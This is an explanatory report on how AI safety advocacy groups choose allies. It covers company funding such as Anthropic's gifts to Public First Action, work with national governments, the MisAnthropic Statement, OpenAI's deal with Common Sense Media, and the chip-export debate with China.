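# Strategies for AI safety advocacy: one close ally, a broad coalition or a multilateral process

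## What advocacy groups are choosing between

AI safety advocacy groups try to change law, policy or company conduct to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. They draft bills, brief officials, pay for election advertising or organise marches. Few have the money or votes to win much alone, so they look for allies, who usually want something in return.

A group that wants to write rules for AI companies may be offered money by one of them. Two American groups take opposite approaches to such gifts. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, took $20 million in February 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of the same size in July. Encode, which also campaigns for AI regulation, says on its *Donate* page that it doesn't accept money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies,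 the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models. It does accept donations from those firms' rank-and-file employees, and reports having received some from employees at every one of the firms.

Both policies are defensible. A developer that asks for regulation of its own industry is an unusual ally, and $40 million pays for a lot of campaigning. But a group that could not survive without one developer's money will find it hard to argue that this developer needs restraining. It might do so anyway, but its staff would know that they could lose the funding.

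### Kinds of organisation

American tax and election law determines much of what each kind of group can do. A research charity is usually a 501(c)(3). Donors can deduct their gifts, and in return the charity must stay out of election campaigns altogether and keep lobbying to a minor part of its work. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) describes a numerical test that most charities can opt into. It lets a charity spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying free of tax, then 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the remainder, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $2 million budget could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators. Much useful work falls outside the limit, since nonpartisan research generally does not count as lobbying, and neither does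 talking to a government agency about something other than legislation.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit. The IRS, the US tax agency, also lets it do some election work, as long as that is not its primary activity. It can usually keep its donors' names private. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4).

Super PACs exist to spend on elections. They may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them, according to the US Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC*. They must report their donors, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), voters see only that organisation's name and not who funded it.

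Protest groups are defined by their method, whatever their legal form. The best known in this field are PauseAI and Stop AI, which both want companies to halt work on the most advanced systems. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, describes small street protests, as well as hunger strikes that a handful of activists aimed at the companies rather than at governments in 2025.

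### Five kinds of tie

A tie, in the sense that matters here, is a lasting link between a group and an ally. It can take five forms:

- money, when the group depends on the ally's grants or donations;
- staff, when people work for both, or move from one to the other and expect to be able to move back;
- endorsement, when one publicly backs the other, as a super PAC does with a candidate;
- privileged advice, when the group gets a private hearing that others do not;
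- shared message, when both ask for the same things in much the same words.

A group can have one of these ties without the others. CFG, a European think tank, takes no money from political parties and does not let governments or corporations be its primary funders. It does seek out politicians across most of the spectrum, so it could end up with a strong advisory tie and no financial one. Public First Action shares a list of policy demands with Anthropic and has received two gifts from it, but Anthropic restricted both gifts to public education and policy work and barred their use to influence any candidate's election. The distinction between policy work and election influence is not always clear. *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, published by Transformer, cites a Public First Action campaign that praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urged voters to call him.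 The campaign does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules because it did not directly tell voters how to vote. The super PACs around Public First Action endorse candidates using money from other donors.

Some of those other people work at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Encode's rule would block such a donation, which a rule against company money alone would allow. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest funders of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that generally opposes strict regulation. But Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, describe OpenAI workers siding with Anthropic, so a group funded by people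 at OpenAI could be on either side of the argument.

### The options

An advocacy group can follow a single-actor strategy, relying mainly on one company, government or political camp for influence. People in the field sometimes call this "alignment" with an ally, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems. A group can instead join a broad coalition, in which organisations with different causes and supporters act together on a shared demand. It can also work through a multilateral process, meaning negotiation, dialogue or joint scientific assessment among many states. Alternatively, the field can divide the work among many separate groups, each with its own allies.

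Real organisations fit these options only roughly. The Center for AI Policy is close to the single-government type. Its director, Green-Lowe, described its mission as convincing Congress directly to pass strong AI safety legislation, in an appeal that warned it would close within 30 days without new donors. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes a group closer to the one-party type, the "AI populists", who want Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI-industry money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has tried to build a wider coalition through a gathering in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly and a visit to Pope Leo XIV.

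| Option | What the group counts on | An organisation close to it |
|---|---|---|
| One company | A developer's money and technical knowledge | Public First Action, with $40 million from Anthropic |
| One government | A state that can bind the leading developers | Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress |
| One party | A party that will legislate when it wins | Tomorrow Together, a super PAC in Gage's populist camp |
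| Broad coalition | Numbers and variety behind one demand | Future of Life Institute, through the Pro-Human Assembly |
| Multilateral process | Rules or findings that many states accept | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works with UN diplomats |
| Many separate groups | Different messengers for different audiences | Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans), sister super PACs |

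The two super PACs in the last row belong to Public First Action's network, so that organisation occupies two rows. It also has donors besides Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift. It relies heavily on one company but still courts both parties.

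### What a choice of ally can gain or cost

Influence is the difference a group makes to what is decided. A group that campaigns for a law that would have passed anyway has had no influence, however good its access. Credibility is how much an audience believes what the group says, and it varies with the audience. A company's backing, for example, may reassure a senator but put off a union. Legitimacy is how justified a group's role in decisions is, or how justified the people affected think it is. These can differ, since people may accept a lobby that they would reject if they knew who paid for it.

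Public First Action's handling of donors shows how pursuing influence can hurt an advocacy group's legitimacy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the organisation had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing whose money it was. More election spending plausibly means more influence, but voters could not see who was trying to sway them. Even if every donor was admirable, this secrecy is bad for the organisation's legitimacy because it demands transparency from AI companies.

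Influence can also depend on what people believe about an ally. When the first Anthropic gift became public, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would back political candidates, and other outlets assumed the same. The restriction on the gift came out only after Transformer asked whether it complied with rules on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that the confusion had probably helped because Public First Action appeared able to compete with Leading the Future, which may have attracted other donors and made it politically safer for politicians to support regulation. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect.

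The same association gives opponents a line of attack. The conservative *Washington Examiner* ran a story about groups that warn of AI's harms under the headline *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). A group with ties to a company should expect to have its independence questioned, though one headline is not evidence that readers came to trust these groups less.

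### Inside and outside strategy

Choosing allies is separate from choosing methods. Tresch (2021), in *Outside Lobbying*, defines inside lobbying as direct interaction with policymakers through advisory boards, consultations or personal contacts. Outside lobbying puts pressure on them through public opinion, with tactics ranging from press releases to boycotts. The studies Tresch reviews show that most groups combine the two, although political scientists long saw outside lobbying as a fallback for groups that lacked access to policymakers. Groups with specific interests, such as business associations, do more inside lobbying than groups that speak for a broad public cause. Some scholars warn that public campaigning can damage private relationships. De Bruycker and Beyers, in *Lobbying strategies and success*, found neither approach inherently more successful in European Union lawmaking.

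A group can use an inside or outside strategy with one ally or with many. The Center for AI Policy did inside work aimed at a single government, while an expert who privately briefs ministers in a dozen countries is doing inside work with many. Tomorrow Together spends on elections to help one party, which is outside strategy with a single ally. PauseAI US also works outside, but it welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions. So a private briefing may fail because of the method rather than because the group had only one ally, and a successful public campaign is not in itself an argument for coalitions.

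### How the field's politics changed

Before 2023, most AI safety work happened out of public view. People worried about advanced AI took safety research jobs at the leading companies or argued for caution from within government and think tanks. This was partly deliberate. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht traces it to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the field grew, and to that movement's early decision to be an elite one with little to offer the general public. The resulting organisations were good at writing for experts, but Leicht thinks their structure, style and leadership make it hard for them to develop broader public appeal.

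In 2023, politicians suddenly needed people to explain AI to them, and many of those best able to do so were also the most worried about it. Leicht describes a package deal in which ministers got a clear account of the technology along with a warning. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met safety advocates repeatedly, and his government set up the AI Safety Institute and held the Bletchley summit. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024, with testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had pushed for.

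The access did not last in Washington. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, and Vice President Vance disavowed safety as the headline theme in a speech at the Paris AI summit. Leicht argues that the old pitch had stopped working for two reasons. Politicians now believed they understood AI, so they had less need for experts to explain it. The experts had also acquired political records, and an aide could quickly look up which side one had taken over SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By then Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats, while Democrats showed little interest in fighting for it. This account of Washington is persuasive, but Leicht was less right about voters, who he thought cared too little about AI for it to matter to politicians. In a November 2026 exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major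 factor in their vote, though that figure may partly reflect objections to data centres rather than fear of a catastrophe.

State legislatures stayed open to safety groups, and several passed AI laws, which made preemption the central federal dispute. A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject, either by setting a national standard or by simply barring the states from acting. Leading the Future wants a single federal law to replace the states' rules. Anthropic (2026) explained with the first gift that Public First Action opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, a position that treats the state laws partly as leverage. The split does not follow party lines neatly. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whom Public First Action backed for governor of Tennessee, had opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from legislating on AI.

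By 2026 the argument had moved into elections and public protest. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and that two former members of Congress founded Public First Action later that year to counter it. AI-focused super PACs on all sides had spent $72.3 million by early November 2026, according to Gage. Protest also grew, and it carried a danger that private briefings never had. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported on a violent attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment.

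## The case for working through one AI company

Anthropic is the best test of this strategy, because few developers could be friendlier to safety groups. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. An alliance that goes wrong with Anthropic would probably go worse with a less sympathetic developer.

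Anthropic's leaders consider the technology they are building dangerous. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company calls its position a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic hopes to raise the industry's standard by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that the pressure on rivals is "hugely more effective" if the company setting the example is "at the frontier".

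An advocacy group that accepts this has a reason to lend the company its credibility, in the hope of policy results it could not get alone.

### From company practice to law

A voluntary precaution can become law in a few steps. One company adopts it, perhaps on outside advice. Rivals copy it when their staff, customers or governments ask why they haven't. Once most leading developers have adopted it, a legislature can require it with little extra burden on them, and the law then binds any company that held out or would like to stop.

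Safety frameworks followed this path fairly closely. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous capabilities it would test for and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework. Anthropic shares the credit with the non-profit now called METR, which had been developing the idea, and with the British government, which pressed companies for safety policies before the Bletchley summit. But a legislature could easily require a document that several companies had already written.

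A friendly company can also help once a bill exists. Industry lobbyists usually argue that a safety rule is unworkable, and legislators often lack the technical knowledge to judge that claim. A developer that already follows the rule can contradict them. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic at first released it only to selected cyber defenders. Amodei also cites strong safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution that hurt the company commercially. Anthropic nevertheless went public in November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes it hard to argue that such precautions ruin a business.

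Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Lansing criticizes Anthropic for opposing the earlier SB 1047 and then endorsing a far weaker bill. That criticism omits Amodei's August 2024 letter to California's governor, in which he wrote that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. The governor still vetoed it. Company support may well have helped SB 53, but the bill also required less than SB 1047, so its passage is poor evidence of how much that support mattered.

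### Anthropic's money and its proposals

A company can influence policy more directly by giving money. Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by July 2026. That money cannot be used to influence elections, and Anthropic said that month that this covered candidates for federal, state and local office. When the company first disclosed a restriction, its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections to Transformer.

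Despite the restriction, the gifts can indirectly support election work. A 501(c)(4) has typically had to keep such work below half of its spending. On that reading, spending $40 million on education could allow Public First Action to spend nearly $40 million on elections, if other donors supplied the money. Transformer warned that the group might have to keep its election spending well below half.

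The stated purpose of the second gift was to make AI policy a more prominent public issue. Anthropic already had proposals for legislators who took an interest. Under its Advanced AI Framework:

- developers would have to test models that could cause a catastrophe, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security;
- governments could check companies' safety claims and impose civil penalties;
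- governments would ultimately have a way to slow or block a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophic harm.

With the July gift, Anthropic also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Stopping distillation would protect Anthropic's products as well as American security, but blocking a dangerous model could seriously hurt its business. The proposals mix self-interest and sacrifice, so a group would need to judge them one at a time.

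In October, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as legislation, so the company had shared a draft with a small number of congressional offices. This is how a company's knowledge is supposed to inform policy. Few advocacy groups could have written a bill on such a technical subject and expected Congress to read it.

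The draft bill disappointed many people in AI safety. It would have overridden parts of state law and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would have supported the request. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Mowshowitz added that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Given the preemption of state law, Mowshowitz was not sure that the bill was better than no bill.

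Mowshowitz was responding to Cimino's reply to the draft's earlier critics. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did. On preemption, Cimino said the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states. Cimino added that the company would revise it to clarify that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Anthropic's friends may have criticized the draft privately, but the company made these concessions after a leak and a weekend of public criticism.

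### When safety becomes expensive

The race to the top depends on precautions that rivals are willing to copy. A company gives up little by publishing a framework, but it could lose its place at the frontier if it stops work on a valuable model while competitors continue. Anthropic changed its behaviour on this last point.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the argument for the change was that a developer pausing alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall danger. The newsletter replied that looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again. Imitation between companies, which was meant to raise standards, would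 then lower them. Heidy Khlaaf, in comments republished by the AI Now Institute, gave a more commercial explanation, that the company was announcing it was "open for business". Amodei defends the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

A company can reasonably want flexibility under uncertainty, but that flexibility is much less useful to an ally that had been telling legislators about the company's promise. The argument against pausing alone is an argument for binding everyone at once, which only law can do. Advocates who work with a company should therefore treat its voluntary commitments as drafts for legislation, and hurry to get the burdensome ones enacted before competition leads the company to reconsider them.

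AI companies face intense competition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked for Encode and whose criticisms prompted Amodei's October reply, listed $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business, which is true, but paying for them requires revenue. Calvin also listed a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment sums up the case for being at the frontier, and it could justify almost any acceleration. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

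Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM reported the reply in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The article still described the Responsible Scaling Policy as setting out when to slow development, seven months after the company had dropped its promise to slow down alone. A company can keep the reputation it earned from a commitment after dropping that commitment, and a group that keeps praising the company helps it do so.

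A group that allies with an AI company also takes on the company's opponents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its safety stance could bring it extra scrutiny and disproportionate regulation. By then, Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the US government. Groups close to Anthropic, which don't share its revenue, run some of the same political risk.

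### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In the preamble, they complain that Anthropic, alone among the companies racing to build superintelligence, presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain.

In a three-sentence statement, the signers say Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to resist what they see as a reckless grab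 for power that the company justifies as benefiting everyone.

The signers are an unusual mix. They include the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all of whom want much slower development. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. So did the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields medallists, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signers by the evening of 19 November. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 five days later.

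Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that led the effort, though the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that it "joined" a coalition. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that Hendrycks told the press the signers "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for the world. Some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and Hendrycks has advised xAI for a symbolic salary.

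Hendrycks has also reportedly said that some groups agreed with the statement in private but were afraid to sign it. This account is second-hand, and fear of losing money is only one possible explanation, since people may also worry about future jobs, private access or friendships at the company. If even a few groups kept quiet for any of these reasons, the public heard less criticism of Anthropic than people in the field privately agreed with. A group's absence from the list of signers doesn't show that money kept it quiet. Of the roughly 90 signers the website displays, none gives Public First Action as an affiliation, but none gives Encode either, and Encode refuses company money.

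Anthropic came closest to replying ten days later, in Nolan's article. A spokesperson repeated the race-to-the-top argument and said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Amodei's October letter is a better defence because it addresses most of the same charges. Besides SB 53 and the biological safeguards, Amodei points to the delayed release of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a gift of 5% of stock to a public benefit fund.

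The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the change and critics discussed it widely. The charge of self-serving lobbying fits parts of the draft bill better than SB 53. Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on what it is compared with. It could be more careful than every rival and still be taking unacceptable risks, which is close to Mowshowitz's view.

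The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, the most ever. The statement probably mattered more inside the safety movement, where it became much harder to call Anthropic the movement's company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that it was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

### Wealth that depends on one share price

A group that refuses Anthropic's corporate donations can still depend on the company's success, because much of the money available for AI safety belongs to people who do well when Anthropic does. Amodei's personal $1 million gift to a super PAC is one example. The company has more than 5,000 employees, and those who hold shares and care about safety are obvious donors. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's most important funders, were early investors. The public benefit fund could be larger than any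 of these sources, since 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion at the valuation of the share sale.

Donors' shareholdings can influence an advocacy group even if no donor gives it instructions. Suppose a group is considering a campaign for a legal halt to the development of more powerful models. Success would reduce the value of its donors' shares and of their future gifts. The staff may campaign anyway, but they have a reason to prefer a milder demand and may act on it without noticing.

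Tallinn has reasonably argued that prominent AI founders can raise money whether or not he invests, so the proceeds might as well pay for safety work, though he accepts that criticism of this policy is fair. If safety groups refused all such money, their opponents would still take money from investors who want less regulation. But a field with dozens of donors can look diverse while nearly all of them hold the same asset. That concentration is also a financial risk. Anthropic's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading and fell towards $1 trillion within days, so a group that had planned its budget around gifts of stock could have seen them lose around two fifths of their value.

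### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

In California, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media allied itself with OpenAI just after the company had helped to defeat a bill the group sponsored. The bill, AB 1064, was meant to protect children who use AI chatbots. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* recounts that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it. The governor vetoed it in October 2025. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media called it "genuinely sad" that big technology companies had fought the bill.

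Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative on children's AI safety, and OpenAI filed a competing one that largely repeated existing law. CalMatters (2026) explains that each contained a clause under which the measure with more "yes" votes would win, so Common Sense could have persuaded a majority of voters and still lost to a weaker measure. On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to use age-assurance technology, give parents control over their children's AI use, and prevent chatbots from encouraging emotional dependency or simulating romance with children. It would also ban advertising aimed at children.

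Common Sense got rid of a well-funded rival, kept several requirements that would change how chatbots treat children, and gained a rich partner for a campaign that needed about 875,000 signatures. By April, according to the encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, OpenAI had pledged $10 million and was the campaign committee's only funder. The company could now present itself as a supporter of child safety. It also avoided a clause that would have let families sue AI companies over harm from chatbots. Common Sense gave up that clause and a ban on phones in schools, according to an account on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Both sides said they might withdraw the measure if lawmakers acted, so the measure could also put pressure on the legislature.

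Two other groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter arguing that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, LAist reported. One complaint was that changing it later would take a two-thirds vote. The measure would have gone into the state constitution, which made its weaknesses harder to accept than those of an ordinary law that legislators could improve the next year.

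Common Sense's deal with OpenAI differs from Public First Action's arrangement with Anthropic because Common Sense could threaten the company with a rival initiative it had filed. Without that initiative, OpenAI would have had little reason to concede anything. The deal still dropped the right to sue, the provision most likely to cost OpenAI money when its product hurt someone. Groups outside the deal had been working on the same problem but had no say in giving up that right.

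### Keeping the freedom to disagree

A cap on the share of funding from one company is the simplest protection. Public First Action had raised about $80 million, including Anthropic's first gift, before Anthropic gave again. If no other money came in, the two gifts made up about 40% of its funding. Under a 20% cap, the $60 million from other donors would have allowed it to accept only $15 million from Anthropic. A group may decide against giving up that much money in an election year. The cap should at least be low enough that the group could survive losing the money. It should also count the company, its executives, its staff and its large investors together, since a fall in the share price or a quarrel with the company could affect them all at once.

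A gift paid in full at the start gives the donor less power over a group than a grant that must be renewed every year. Groups should sell donated shares promptly, so that their reserves do not rise and fall with the share price of the company they may need to criticise.

Disclosure should cover the terms of a gift as well as its size. If Anthropic and Public First Action had published the restriction on the February gift when they announced it, they would have prevented the confusion over what the money could pay for. Disclosure lets outsiders look for signs of influence, but it does not remove dependence, and experiments on how audiences react to a declared funder are only partly reassuring.

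The best evidence that a group is independent is a record of opposing something its funder wants. Groups can make this easier by publishing their demands before they take the money, then judging every company, including their donor, against the same list. Amodei has said that a company of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism almost daily, so Anthropic has little reason to object when an ally criticizes it. Public First Action already has a suitable standard, since it opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Publicly assessing Anthropic's draft bill against that standard would be better evidence of the group's independence than any assurance that donors have no say.

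## The case for working through one national government

Laws bind AI companies more firmly than voluntary safety promises, which a company can drop when they become expensive. Few governments can write laws that bind the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, and most of their serious competitors are Chinese. A smaller country can set conditions for selling AI within its borders, but the US government has authority over the American companies' staff, data centres and exports. An advocacy group with a small budget therefore has a good reason to spend most of it in Washington.

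National executives can also act much faster than legislatures, because they can make requests of companies without waiting for a bill to pass. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of a capable new model, GPT-5.6, because the Trump administration asked it to.

Officials who move that fast need technical advice at short notice. Advocates can give some of it in briefings, as they did in 2023, but sympathetic staff inside the government are more useful when someone has to decide. The Horizon Fellowship placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden presidency. One of its funders was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has made catastrophic risk one of its main causes.

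### What survived from 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The taskforce hired researchers from AI companies and universities, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. People who shared the advocates' worries led the work from the start. Advocacy doesn't fully explain the government's decisions, because Sunak had other motives, including wanting to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation.

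The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute its predecessor had created, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. It kept its access to companies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the organisations that spent weeks before release attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable public model at the time.

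President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, so Congress did not have to vote on the order.

Advocates reached the Biden administration largely through people they had funded or trained. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a small circle around the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. The circle included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who both went on to advise the White House on technology. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND, a large policy research organisation.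 The article draws on reporting by *WIRED* that credits this circle with key work on the 2022 controls on chip exports to China. The evidence that the circle shaped Biden's executive order on AI is less direct.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his new term. Biden had created the reporting duty with only a signature, so Trump could end it the same way. The testing body that Biden's government had set up in the Commerce Department survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions nearly two years of testing the company's models with the US government before release, a period that covers both presidencies.

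Both institutes probably survived because their work is useful even to a government that doubts the catastrophic risks. Whittlestone notes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that monitoring AI capabilities helps officials who care about innovation identify trends, and helps those who care about security prepare for outside threats. Neither institute could forbid a release, so companies had little reason to lobby to abolish them. In the United States, advocates kept a body that could examine models but lost the rule that required developers to report on them.

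### Safety through an American lead

Some people in AI safety want both a friendly government and an American lead over China, which they regard as a safety measure in itself.

Dario Amodei gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy" and credited a RAND draft. A group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to keep pace. Once ahead, the allies would offer a share of AI's economic benefits to authoritarian states that moved towards liberal democracy. The others would face the allies' superior, AI-enhanced military.

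America's lead over China matters for safety because a developer with a rival close behind has little time to test, repair or reconsider its models. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China in 2025, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. It also estimates that safety rules like those in SB 53 might add 1% to the cost of training a model, and a stricter second round perhaps another 1%. American developers could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, rather than ten times.

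Chip exports make a far larger difference. The essay cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026:

| Chip policy | New American computing power compared with China's |
|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 times as much |
| Controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times as much |
| Legal sales of advanced chips to China | About twice as much |

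On these figures, someone who opposes safety rules for fear of China but favours selling it chips has their priorities backwards. The essay names David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, as an example. It also argues that some safety measures would help the United States compete. Stronger security at AI companies would protect their models from Chinese spies, and location tags on chips would expose smugglers and make a future international pause easier to verify.

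The weak point is the assumption that an advantage in computing power gives a country a long lead in time. If the lead were eighteen months, a government could require three months of testing and give up a sixth of it. But in December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores and put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights only about three months behind the best public American ones. Three months of testing would use up that lead. Supporters of the export controls can reply that China would have caught up already without them, which may be true but is hard to check. They also have to persuade a government with other interests, which agreed under Trump in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

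A lead in AI is useful for safety only if someone uses it to work on safety, but under the entente strategy the allies would scale quickly. A group that helps to win export controls gives more time to whoever runs the American companies and government, without any guarantee of how they will use it.

### Who benefits from the race story

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Safety advocates and technology companies have both noticed this. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk. The paper traces how technology companies have used the race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation.

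Their examples go back to 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", meaning a state programme to build AI as capable as people across most tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

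Advocates who use the race with China to argue for chip controls should worry that an official who believes China must not win can just as easily conclude that American companies need freedom from safety rules. Sacks, the White House adviser, reasoned this way about Biden's order, which he said "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

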